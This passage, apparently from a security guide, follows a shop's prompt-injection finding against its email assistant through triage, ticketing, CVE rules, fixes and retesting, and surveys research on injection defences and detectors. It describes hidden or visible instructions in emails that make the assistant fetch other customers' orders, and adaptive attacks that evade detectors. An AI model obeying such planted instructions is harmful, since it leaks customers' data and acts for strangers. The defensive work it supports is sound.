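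The main results come from older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and current ones may well do better. Feng and colleagues tried the more advanced model on only four reports. The agreed scores are also imperfect because a vendor may negotiate a researcher's score down, and two published ratings disagreed on three of those four reports. But bounty researchers usually earn more for severe flaws, so they tend to make flaws sound serious, and a testing firm that wants its report to look impressive could write the same way.

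If the shop uses a model, it should ask the model for each metric's value and the sentence in the record that supports it, and accept "unknown" as an answer. An ordinary CVSS calculator should then compute the score, because two of the models gave 9.8 for a set of values whose correct score is 10.0. A person should make the final decision, especially for findings the model rates as Critical.

The shop may also prefer not to send details of an unrepaired flaw to an outside provider. Smaller models that it could run on its own computers did worse than the large ones at first. After extra training on about 4,000 other reports, the best of them chose the right level 56% of the time. Feng and colleagues consider this figure optimistic because they picked the training settings using the same 240 reports.

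## Moving findings into the defect tracker and to the right owner

SA-07 now has a category and a severity, but it is still in the testers' files. The engineers who will repair the order lookup take their work from the defect tracker and may never open the testers' report, so someone has to move the finding into the tracker. BSIMM's activity PT1.2 covers this step.

NIST expects the same in its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of recommended practices for organisations that produce software. The latest draft, NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), recommends recording and triaging every issue found in testing in the development team's workflow or issue tracker, and cites PT1.1 and PT1.2 as references. Other tasks are to confirm vulnerabilities, choose a response to each based on its risk, and look for root causes. In April 2026 the web page for NIST's *Secure Software Development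 Framework* still listed version 1.1 as final. The framework describes outcomes and leaves the method to each organisation, so one could adopt it and still lose findings.

### Delivery and import

Testers can deliver each finding as they confirm it or hold them all for the final report. Waiting gives them time to notice that two findings have the same cause. But the testers recorded SA-07 on 14 January and finish on 22 January, so waiting would let the live assistant leak orders for at least eight more days. If the testers deliver findings immediately, they may learn more about one after the shop has opened a ticket for it, making the ticket out of date.

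The shop can combine the two. The testers phone about urgent findings, as the scope requires, send other confirmed findings each evening, and correct them as they learn more. When the final report arrives, someone at the shop writes a ticket number beside every finding to catch any that were missed.

Without that check, a report can remain a PDF in somebody's inbox. According to Help Net Security's *The 2026 State of Pentesting*, when teams rely on PDFs and handmade tickets, context disappears, nobody clearly owns the finding, and nobody can see whether a fix is ready to retest. The article promotes PlexTrac, a product that automates the transfer, and gives no figures, but the problems are believable. For example, a person retyping SA-07 might shorten the steps to "send the attached email" and leave out the instructions to clear the message history and repeat the attempt 50 times.

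Alternatively, a script can read the testers' data and create tickets through the tracker's API. This preserves the details but introduces other mistakes. If the two systems name their severity levels differently, every ticket may get the default level. If someone runs the script twice, every finding may get two tickets. The script should use the testers' reference number as a key, so that a second import of SA-07 updates the existing ticket. It should also put new tickets in a triage queue, not directly in the teams' lists, and link to the restricted folder instead of copying the attack text.

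For a dozen findings, typing may be quicker than writing a script, and it forces somebody to read each one.

### Confirmation by the shop

The shop needs a rule that nobody may close a ticket as "cannot reproduce" until they have matched the model version and settings, made enough attempts for the measured success rate (36 for SA-07), and asked the testers for help. Without that rule, an engineer could close SA-07 after one failed attempt. Engineers should start confirming findings during the test, because by March the testers may have moved on to another client.

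An engineer can also check SA-07 more quickly by sending a single request directly to the lookup. Engineers should generally start with the part of a finding that fails every time.

Confirming a finding can also take too long. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026), which runs an international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, held a forum on vulnerabilities discovered with AI. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that engineers can spend more time debating whether a weakness is exploitable than they would need to fix it. That applies to the lookup, which takes an afternoon to repair, but less to a new filter for suspicious emails. The filter might block real customers, so the shop should be sure of the problem before installing it.

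### When two successful prompts are one defect

If every email that leaks an order gets its own ticket, the orders team may receive 20 tickets for one missing check. To decide whether two tickets are duplicates, the triager should ask whether a single repair would stop both attacks.

The CVE Program uses a similar test when it numbers vulnerabilities. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), vulnerabilities that developers can fix independently should get separate numbers. Conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination, such as a particular arithmetic error and a memory error that occurs only after it, count as one vulnerability.

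The table applies this test to some invented results from the shop:

| Two results | Defects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden note and a fake message from a courier both leak an order. | One | An ownership check in the lookup stops both. |
| The same hidden note leaks an order through the lookup and a stranger's earlier messages through retrieval. | Two | Each function needs its own check. |
| One email leaks an order, and another makes the assistant promise £500. | Two | The ownership check stops only the leak. |
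| Two different scripts run in the staff console. | One | Displaying replies as plain text stops both. |

Software that looks for duplicates by comparing wording would probably get the first two rows wrong.

It is better for the triager to group findings by the most specific repair that an engineer can finish. If the triager uses a cause as broad as "the model can be manipulated", nearly every finding becomes a duplicate of one ticket that nobody can close.

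If the cause is not yet known, the shop can start with one ticket, just as the CVE rules recommend a single number when it is unclear whether two issues can be fixed independently. The ticket must include both attacks. Otherwise an engineer may fix the fault behind the first email and close the ticket while the second email still works.

A finding may also duplicate an older ticket. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the CVE forum that organisations sometimes find a vulnerability themselves and receive the same finding from outside months later. The triager should search closed tickets too, including those that ended in risk acceptance. If a manager accepted a weakness because an attack seemed impractical, a working attack is a reason to reconsider that decision.

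One finding can also lead to more tickets. NIST recommends reviewing software for similar vulnerabilities once the root cause is known. For example, an engineer who finds that the order lookup doesn't check ownership should look for the same flaw in the function that retrieves earlier messages.

### Splitting the order leak

SA-07 is one finding but contains two defects. An ownership check would stop the leak but leave the assistant obeying strangers, who could still try to make it promise refunds. Removing hidden text from emails would block this particular attack but leave the lookup open to any visible instruction that worked. The shop therefore creates a parent ticket for the whole attack chain and a child ticket for each defect:

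| | Parent | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | SHOP-310: An email can obtain another customer's order (SA-07) | SHOP-311: Order lookup does not check who owns an order | SHOP-312: Assistant follows instructions hidden in emails |
| Owner | Manager responsible for the assistant | Lead engineer, orders team | Lead engineer, assistant team |
| Task | Coordinate the repairs and answer the testers' questions | Confirm in code that the order belongs to the verified sender | Remove text that a human reader could not see |
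| CVSS 3.1 score | 7.5 (High) | 4.9 (Medium) | 0 |
| Deadline | 5 February | 20 January | 5 February |

If the tracker sorts tickets by their individual scores, both child tickets will rank too low. They should have the parent ticket's priority until a fix breaks the chain.

The lookup fix is due before 22 January so that the testers have a repaired version when they repeat serious attacks on the live system that day. Customers need protection sooner, so on 14 January the head of engineering switches off order lookups in the live assistant and has staff answer those emails. NIST recommends adding temporary mitigations like this to the plan when a permanent fix is not yet available.

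The organization should count deadlines from the day it receives a finding. If it counted from the day someone took ownership, a ticket could wait in the triage queue for a month without being late.

The second child ticket has a small, definite task because a ticket to "stop prompt injection" would miss every deadline, and engineers would soon ignore it. Visible injected instructions may still work after this fix, so the shop must decide separately how to handle the remaining risk.

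### Finding the right owner

Each ticket needs one owner, even if several teams contribute. For example, the platform team manages the service account that the lookup uses, but the orders team owns the repair.

A finding that begins with a prompt tends to go to whoever works on the model. If the assistant team received all of SA-07, it might rewrite the system prompt, reduce the success rate from 8% to 2%, and consider the job done, even though the lookup would still return any order. At the CVE forum, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that identifying the right product or engineering team becomes difficult when there are many findings.

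The shop can prepare by naming an owner for every connection on the testers' map of the application. Any finding that does not match a connection on the map goes to the manager responsible for the assistant, who keeps it until another team accepts it.

Other findings have different destinations:

| Finding | Owner | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes a cruel reply to a distressed customer. | The customer-service policy team decides what the reply should be, and then the assistant team makes the change. | The policy team does not use the tracker and never sees the ticket. |
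| The staff console runs with debug mode on. | Platform team | Someone changes the setting by hand, and the next release restores it. |
| The search index returns another customer's messages. | The team that runs retrieval | The assistant team adds a sentence to the system prompt instead. |
| The model obeys any text that imitates the provider's format for system instructions. | Model provider, with an owner at the shop | Someone emails the provider and closes the ticket. |

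### Reporting a flaw to the model provider

It is often hard to tell whether a fault is in the model. Zafran, a security company, says the fault may be in the model's weights, the retrieval pipeline, the tool-calling logic, the dataset or the hosting configuration. The testers can narrow it down by sending the attack to the model through the provider's interface, without the shop's documents, tools or system prompt. If the attack still works, the provider may be able to help. If it works only in the shop's application, the provider will probably send the report back.

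Providers vary widely in what they accept. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers 264 companies whose products depend substantially on AI, drawn from lists by the research firm Gartner, with data up to August 2025. Piao and colleagues found no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among model providers, about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities and only 8% had no channel.

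The table shows how often the policies explicitly included or excluded some types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

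Eight companies excluded flaws with too little demonstrable impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Five excluded flaws that researchers could not reproduce consistently, and two excluded flaws they could not patch. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

Companies were most willing to accept flaws described by their effect on security. A finding described as "an email makes the model disclose another person's data" is more likely to be accepted than one described as "we jailbroke the model", even if the attack text is the same. Reporting how many repeated attempts succeeded also helps answer objections about reproducibility.

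These counts are small, and a company's policy does not always match what it does. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Policies also change. Piao and colleagues placed OpenAI among eight companies that accepted reports of AI problems only through a separate, unpaid channel, but OpenAI has since opened its bounty programme for safety problems.

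Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the provider or tell researchers which AI services they use. When forwarding a report, the company should send the shortest version of the attack that still works, after removing customer data and its own system prompt. It should then record the provider's reference number and keep its own ticket open. The company cannot set the provider's deadline, and 35% of the policies that mentioned AI gave no commitment on response times. The ticket's owner therefore needs a date for checking progress and a way to limit the harm in the meantime.

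### When a flaw gets a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier is a public reference number that lets different organisations know they are discussing the same vulnerability. CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and the authority is often the company that makes the product. Under rules in force since 25 August 2026, an authority should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its area of responsibility and the vulnerability is public or will be made public. It cannot refuse solely because the product uses AI, and it should not wait for a fix before assigning the number.

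The supplier gets the first chance to assign the CVE number. If the vulnerability is already public and the supplier refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, the CVE Program can direct another authority to assign one if it agrees that a vulnerability exists.

Behaviour with no security impact should not get a number, and neither should a flaw in a product that was never publicly available. Bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method does not normally qualify either, so an email that only evades the shop's injection filter would not get one.

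SA-07 probably would not get a number. The shop built the assistant for itself, does not plan to publish the flaw, and can fix it without anyone else acting. If the shop had bought the assistant from a company that supplied hundreds of other shops, they would all need to know about the flaw, and the shop should ask that company to assign a number. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists a real example, CVE-2024-3303. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a software development platform, and customers can see from the record which versions are affected.

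Assigning CVE numbers to models themselves is more contentious. NVIDIA argues that a model is usually the wrong thing to number because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load it. NVIDIA publishes models, so this view suits its interests. However, CVE Board minutes record a similar opinion from the programme's AI working group, which was drafting a guide on when to assign CVE numbers to AI flaws.

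The rules for shared components lead to the same conclusion in a case like SA-07. If developers can use a component securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number; otherwise, all the affected products share one. Developers can secure an order lookup even when strangers can manipulate the model that calls it, so a missing ownership check is the application's vulnerability.

### The cost of checking machine-written findings

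All these steps require someone to have time to read the findings. Language models now produce many more findings, as the open-source project curl, whose software transfers data between computers, has seen. Volunteers and a few paid developers check the vulnerability reports that strangers send to the project.

According to LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July 2025, about a fifth of submissions were AI-generated nonsense and only about 5% were genuine. The project was then receiving about two reports a week.

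Stenberg says the nonsense reports have since practically gone. In April 2026, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and that almost every report was written with the help of AI. But in May the project was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes.

| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
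| Reports per week | About 2 | At least 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | About 5% | 15% to 16% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities per week | About 0.1 | About 1 |
| Other reports per week | About 2 | About 6 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. Reports became three times as accurate, but the developers had to check about three times as many that turned out not to be vulnerabilities. Some of that work was still useful, because more of these reports identified ordinary bugs. The project accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026. Pinggy (2026), a software company, blamed worthless AI reports for the break, but Stenberg's posts suggest the problem was the number of credible ones.

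Participants in the CVE forum described similar pressure. Some said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before, and the organisers identified triage as the main bottleneck in their summary of the responses. Nearly half of those polled worked on receiving and checking reports, so the poll may overstate the burden on other teams. Polished writing no longer helps identify good reports, and some reports refer to files and functions that do not exist.

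The shop has an advantage over curl because it chooses who sends it findings. Suppose its testers' tool produces 200 candidate findings, 15% are real, and each candidate takes 45 minutes to check. Checking them all takes 150 hours, or five hours for each real finding. If the testers deliver the raw list, the shop's engineers do that work during the two weeks they set aside for repairs. The contract should therefore require the testing firm to check findings before delivery.

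The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* offers a model for that clause. Participating AI companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and check for duplicates before they assign a CVE identifier. The shop should also avoid paying per finding, because a firm could then earn more by reporting 20 successful prompts as separate findings when they all exploit the same missing check.

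Software can do some of the checking. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described to the forum a system that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, then prepares a summary for a person to validate. The shop could have a script check whether the tool named in a finding exists and whether the planted address appears in the logs. The shop should be more careful about letting a language model reject findings. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models can misclassify findings, fail without a clear sign, or be manipulated, and a report on prompt injection may well contain a working attack.

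## Fixing, retesting and closing

Once the shop's order lookup has an ownership check, a short test will show whether it works. It is much harder to stop the assistant from following instructions in strangers' emails, or to show that it has stopped.

### Fixes in order of firmness

| Fix | Example at the shop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the capability | The assistant loses the order lookup, and staff answer those emails. | Another tool reaches the same data. |
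| Enforce permissions outside the model | The lookup refuses any order that does not belong to the sender. | The rule has a gap, or the attacker changes a detail that the rule allows. |
| Encode the output | The staff console displays replies as plain text. | The text is still false or cruel. |
| Require human approval | Staff read certain replies before they go out. | A tired reviewer approves a harmful one. |
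| Filter the input | A detector blocks emails that look like attacks. | Attackers reword the email, or the filter blocks real customers. |
| Change the instructions | The system prompt tells the model to ignore instructions in emails. | The model follows them anyway. |
| Change the model | The shop switches to a model that resists injection better. | Attackers find wording that works on the new model. |

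Removing a capability, enforcing permissions and encoding output work regardless of the model's output. The other fixes only make an attack less likely to succeed. Nagaraja and Bahsi sort controls by whether they make a weakness harder to reach, make it harder to exploit, or limit the damage. The shop could limit the damage by letting the service account read only orders from the last 90 days, which would help even if somebody later broke the ownership check.

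### Capabilities, permissions and output

On 14 January, the head of engineering switched off order lookups in the live assistant so that no email could misuse them. After removing a capability, a company should check what the agent can still reach, as Trail of Bits advises, because the agent may have another route to the same data, such as the terminal commands in Google's Antigravity editor.

Enforcing permissions keeps the tool but puts code between it and the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares this approach with weaker defences on two small open models, using 156 attacks on each combination of defence and model. The table shows how many attacks achieved their goal.

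| Defence | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Instructions to ignore injected text | 65% | 55% |
| The same instructions, with marks on untrusted text | 42% | 40% |
| Marks on untrusted text and a detector | 10% | 0% |
| A list of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Careful checks on the details of each call | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions limited to the current task | 1% | 8% |

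Under the strictest permissions, the models still requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, so the protection came from the code. The few attacks that succeeded made the model write a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. The detector's 0% is less reassuring than it looks because nobody adapted the attacks to evade it.

Badly written checks miss some attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues also tried 33 working variants of their attacks, using tricks such as adding a second recipient to a permitted one. A simple check would have let 18 of them through, a careful check 6, and task-limited permissions 1. At the shop, the easiest mistake would be to let the model supply the sender's address to the lookup. An injected note could then provide both order 48190 and its owner's address, and the check would pass. The lookup has to get the sender's address from the mail system.

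Permission checks also tend to miss attacks that alter a detail of a permitted action. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 such cases for *Beyond Instruction Override*. In one, a buyer's dispute evidence includes a claim for a refund of $1,074.99, although the platform's order record allows only $899.99. The agent's task is to settle the dispute, so issuing a refund breaks no rule about which tools it may use. Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence and 15.4% with Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls.

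Progent did much better in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), where standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and an attack designed to bypass it succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, the bypass test used a single weak attack on one weak model, and the protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls for each task. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but the type of attack probably explains much of the gap, since Zhang and colleagues' attacks generally didn't need a forbidden tool.

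A stricter system, CaMeL, tracks where each value came from and accepts an amount or a recipient only from a trusted source. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it cut attack success to 1.3%, but agents completed only 13.3% of their ordinary tasks with it, compared with 95.3% without it. The same idea seems more practical as a single narrow rule. If the shop ever lets its assistant issue refunds, code should take the amount from the order record and ignore any figure in the email.

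Encoding output means replacing characters that have a special meaning in a web page, such as angle brackets, with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text. A script in a customer's email then appears in the staff console as harmless text. Developers have to encode the text everywhere the application displays it. The addresses of links and images need a separate check, because a normal web address still works after encoding.

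### Approval, filters, instructions and models

Human approval depends on people noticing what is wrong. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who at first catches 90% of harmful requests and gets worse with tiredness and repeated requests. With no permission checks, an attacker who fully controlled the model always got a severe action approved. Even a reviewer who never tired failed 93% of the time. This happens because someone who misses one harmful request in ten has an 88% chance of approving at least one of 20.

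Automatically refusing everything after one approval request cut the failure rate to 17%. These figures rest on assumptions about reviewers, and nobody has checked them against real staff. They still suggest that the shop should require approval for only a few kinds of reply, such as any that mentions compensation, and limit the number of approval requests per conversation.

Changing the model's instructions is the easiest fix and among the weakest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two common versions. One marks text so that the model can tell trusted parts from untrusted ones, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks with fixed wording succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better wording raised the success rate to over 95% against both. One successful attack presented the attacker's task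 as something the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted.

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences in all, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most were originally published with attack success rates near zero. They gave their attackers large computing budgets, so a casual attacker would do worse. However, a competition with more than 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks against the marked text.

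Changing the model can help more. In Chen and colleagues' browser tests, adaptive attacks succeeded about three times as often against the least resistant model as against the most resistant. But a new model may answer ordinary customers differently, and the shop's earlier measurements will be out of date.

Filters can catch some injections that the main model would follow. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models as agents and as detectors. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model recognised it as an attack when asked separately. Perplexity, where several of these researchers work, has published the most detailed results for such a filter.

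### Perplexity's response to the Comet audit

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the April 2025 audit by Trail of Bits had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits' account gives no retest results, so readers can't tell which of the five exploits stopped working or which change stopped them.

In August 2025 the browser company Brave found another injection flaw in Comet. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* explains that Comet passed part of a web page to its model without separating it from the user's instructions. Fixing the reported exploits had not prevented this kind of attack, although Brave's attack may have needed features that did not exist in April.

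Perplexity then released BrowseSafe, a model that detects injections in web pages. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, a fast detector checks each page while the agent works, a larger model examines uncertain cases, and Perplexity uses borderline ones for retraining. Perplexity reported a detection rate of 91%, falling to 76% for multilingual attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* describes a test soon afterwards by the security company Lasso, whose researchers reported getting past the model 36% of the time after a few hours with standard techniques.

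Chen and colleagues developed a newer detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, and placed it in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They then repeated their adaptive attacks with and without it.

| Result | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
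| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked about 95% of the pages with the original injections, but an attacker who could revise each failed attempt still succeeded on most tasks, almost always with a page the detector had let through. The detector also blocked 7% of harmless pages. Its main benefit was to slow attackers down by forcing them to make more attempts, which gives a company more chances to notice them.

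*Building Browser Agents* (2025) calls even a minimal failure rate unacceptable for agents that can use email or bank accounts. That is right if a filter is the only protection, but less so if code limits what a successful injection can do. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) traces similar flaws in several AI browsers to inadequate isolation. This suggests a firmer fix, having the browser stop an agent that is reading one site from acting on another where the user is logged in.

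### Retesting the ownership check

The orders team finishes SHOP-311, the ticket for the lookup, on 19 January. An engineer who did not write the fix repeats the testers' direct check on the copy of the application. For each of the 20 invented customers, the engineer requests that customer's order as somebody else, and the lookup must refuse all 20 requests. It must then return each order to its owner, because a lookup that refused every request would also stop the leak.

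The engineer also tries two order numbers in one request, a number with extra spaces, and an email with a forged sender address. Each test has one correct result, so running it once is enough.

The shop releases the fix on 20 January but at first turns lookups back on only for the invented customers. On 22 January the testers repeat the original attack on the live system, and it reveals no addresses. The shop then closes SHOP-311 as fixed and restores lookups for everyone.

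### Retesting the response to injected instructions

SHOP-312, the ticket for the assistant following hidden instructions, takes until 5 February. The engineers write code that removes text a human reader cannot see. They also add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to treat emails only as information. The logs show whether the hidden note still reaches the model, so that part of the retest is also pass or fail.

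An attacker could still write the same note in black, so the retest has to use a visible version. The shop has paid the testers to send it on 8 February. The January results still serve as a baseline. The earlier version of the application discarded colours and kept the words, so the model receives the same note as it did then.

The testers should count how often the model requests order 48190, as it did in nine of the 50 attempts in January, rather than how many addresses leak. The repaired lookup rejects that request, so no addresses would leak even if the model followed the note every time.

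In the retest, the model makes no such request in 50 attempts. If the rate were still 18%, this would happen in only about one in 20,000 retests, so the changes have clearly helped. But the true rate could still be almost 6%, and a different wording of the note might work far more often. The testers should therefore spend a few more hours rewriting the note and record how many versions they try.

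The shop can't honestly call this fixed, so it marks the ticket as "reduced" and attaches a risk acceptance:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | Reduced, 8 February 2027 |
| Changes made | Code removes hidden text. Version 32 of the system prompt tells the model to treat emails as information. |
| Result | The model requested the wrong order in 9 of 50 attempts before the changes and 0 of 50 after them. |
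| Remaining risk | A reworded email may still make the assistant write something false or offensive. |
| Reason for accepting it | The lookup refuses other customers' orders, the assistant can email only the sender, and staff approve any reply that mentions compensation. |
| Accepted by | Helen Marsh, manager responsible for the assistant |
| Review date | 10 May 2027 |
| Ends early if | The model changes, the assistant gets a new tool or wider access, or somebody finds an attack that works. |

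The person responsible for any harm that might follow should sign the acceptance, rather than an engineer who only wants to clear the ticket. Once it is signed, the shop can also close the parent ticket, SHOP-310, because the attack chain no longer works and SHOP-312 still has its own owner.

### Whether the tracker needs a "reduced" state

Most trackers have only open and closed tickets, and neither state suits SHOP-312. If the shop closes it as fixed, a developer who later adds a refund tool may assume that injection is no longer a problem. If the ticket stays open, it will be overdue for years, and engineers will learn to ignore overdue security tickets. A separate state for partly repaired weaknesses lets the developer find them all in one search.

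The objections to adding a "reduced" state are mostly about how people would use it. A team under pressure could rewrite a system prompt, show a lower success rate and mark a defect as reduced when it could have fixed the code. Reporting software may also count the new state as closed, so managers would see better figures than they should. Many trackers already let a team close a ticket as "risk accepted", which may be enough for a company with only two or three such tickets.

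The separate state seems worth having, as long as moving a ticket into it is difficult and the ticket can easily be moved out again. The shop could require measured results from before and after the change, a signed acceptance, and a statement that there is no available fix that would work regardless of what the model writes. SHOP-311 would fail that last condition. The tracker should also reopen the ticket automatically on the review date. If it can't, keeping the ticket open with a distant deadline is safer.

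### Turning findings into regression tests

In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) proposes a way to keep findings useful after the testers leave. The framework, which draws on work with an assistant in a clinical research platform, divides adversarial testing into two stages. In exploration, testers or automated tools search for inputs that make the application break its rules, and the team turns some of the successful inputs into repeatable test cases. In consolidation, the team adds those cases to a permanent test suite.

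At the shop, exploration produced the email about merged parcels, and consolidation produces two tests. The ownership test calls the lookup directly and needs no model, so it can run with the ordinary software tests after every code change. The injection test sends the visible note 50 times and counts requests for the wrong order. The suite also needs ordinary customer emails, because an assistant that refused every question would pass all the security tests.

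Zhou compares each new run with earlier results to look for broken rules. The assistant may word its replies differently each time, as long as it doesn't leak more or refuse less reliably than before. The framework sets no pass thresholds, but Zhou recommends that organisations decide in advance which results will block a release.

### Setting a pass threshold

A single wrong order fails the ownership test. It is harder to set a threshold for the injection test, because the shop has accepted that the model may occasionally follow the note. The table shows how often the assistant would pass a test of 50 attempts at different true rates of following the note.

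| True rate of wrong requests | Passes if no wrong request is allowed | Passes if one is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 91% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% |
| 18%, as in January | Less than 0.01% | 0.06% |

If the shop allowed no wrong requests, it would block about two in five releases with a 1% error rate, which it could probably accept. Allowing one wrong request would avoid most of these false alarms and still almost certainly detect a return to January's rate. It would be less reliable at detecting a smaller increase, since an assistant with a 5% error rate would pass more than a quarter of the time.

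A larger suite also produces more false alarms. If the suite contained 20 attacks that each worked 1% of the time, at least one would fail the more lenient test in about 85% of runs. Before reopening a ticket, the shop should therefore repeat the attack another 300 times, which costs about £15, and compare its success rate with the rate the shop accepted. The shop should allow no failures in tests of attacks that would cause real harm, such as sending customer data to a stranger.

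### When to rerun the tests and reopen a ticket

Zhou recommends rerunning the suite after a change of model or provider, a change to the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents, or a major update to those documents. Larger changes call for more testing. The shop should add changes to tools, since a new tool can make an old injection much more harmful. Its rules could look like this:

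| Change | What the shop runs |
|---|---|
| Any code release | Ownership test and other pass-or-fail tests |
| New model version or provider | Whole suite, then new attacks by a tester |
| New tool or wider permissions | Whole suite, new attacks aimed at that tool, and a review of every "reduced" ticket |
| New system prompt | All injection tests and the ordinary customer emails |
| New retrieval code or a large update to the documents | Tests in which the attack arrives through retrieved text |
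| No known change | Whole suite once a month, in case the provider has altered the model |

The shop reopens SHOP-311 if an ownership test fails. It reopens SHOP-312 if the model's rate of wrong requests rises above the accepted level, a condition in the risk acceptance changes, or the review date arrives. A new attack that needs a different repair should get its own ticket, linked to the old one. If an old attack stops working after a model update, the shop should keep the test, because the next update could bring the weakness back.

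### Why passing old attacks is not enough

A clean run of the suite shows that known attacks have not returned, but new ones may still work. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares 40 older test cases with 40 newly generated variants on models with no added defences. Attack success rose from 5% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 45% for GPT-4o mini, so testing only the older cases would have made GPT-4o mini look safe. The new cases sometimes had different tasks and goals, so novelty may not explain the whole increase.

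Real attacks also change. Chen and colleagues sorted injections from live websites by type, place on the page and the attacker's goal. They had seen 481 combinations of these by the end of 2025, and another 133 appeared in the first nine months of 2026. A test suite the shop froze in January would contain none of the combinations that appeared later that year.

Trail of Bits recommends building a library of injection techniques and running them regularly. Between external tests, the shop can add attacks from published research and its own logs. It should also give the library to the next external testers on their first day, so they spend their time on attacks the library does not contain.

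## What the published figures show

The shop repaired its order lookup six days after the testers recorded the leak. It took 25 days to make the assistant less likely to follow hidden instructions and to confirm the change. Few companies publish records like these, so most figures come from firms that sell penetration tests and combine their clients' results. In 2026, three of these firms, Cobalt, CyberCX and BreachLock, published separate figures for AI-enabled applications.

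### The datasets

For Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), the research firm Cyentia Institute analysed more than 16,500 tests that Cobalt had carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of the findings in AI applications as high risk, a category that includes critical findings. The *State of Pentesting Report 2026* compares this with 12% across all tests, whereas Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) gives 12% as the share in every other type of test. The difference hardly matters, because if AI applications produced 5% of all findings, 12% overall would mean about 11% in the other tests.

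Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) also put the share at 32%, using AI tests from 2022 to early 2025. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) treats the repeated result as proof that the high rate was not just due to inexperience in the first year. That conclusion is too strong, because the newer figure covers five years and probably includes many of the same tests.

The *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026) covers 2023 to 2025 and draws on more than 7,500 engagements of all kinds for over 1,400 customers of CyberCX, an Australian security company that is part of Accenture. Half of the company's tests of AI applications produced at least one severe finding, meaning one rated critical or high, compared with 26% of its tests of web applications. The rates for desktop software (58%) and internal networks (71%) were higher than for AI applications.

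BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 4,970 tests over 12 months and is the firm's first to treat AI applications as a separate category. Testers rated 12.7% of the findings in these applications as critical or high, the highest share for any type of test. BreachLock's founder cautions that the sample is "early". The smallest of the firm's seven test categories, which was probably AI applications, made up 2% of the total, or about 100 tests.

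| Dataset | Size | Period | What it counts | AI applications | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt, 2026 | Over 16,500 tests of all kinds | Five years | High-risk findings | 32% | 12% overall or elsewhere |
| Cobalt, 2025 | AI tests, from a set of over 16,000 tests | 2022 to early 2025 | High-risk findings | 32% | Highest of any test type |
| CyberCX, 2026 | Over 7,500 engagements and 70,000 findings | 2023 to 2025 | Tests with a severe finding | 50% | 26% for web applications |
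| BreachLock, 2026 | 4,970 tests and 531,770 findings | 12 months | Critical or high findings | 12.7% | About 1% overall |

BreachLock reports an average of about one critical or high finding per test, while its totals work out to an average of 107 findings per test.

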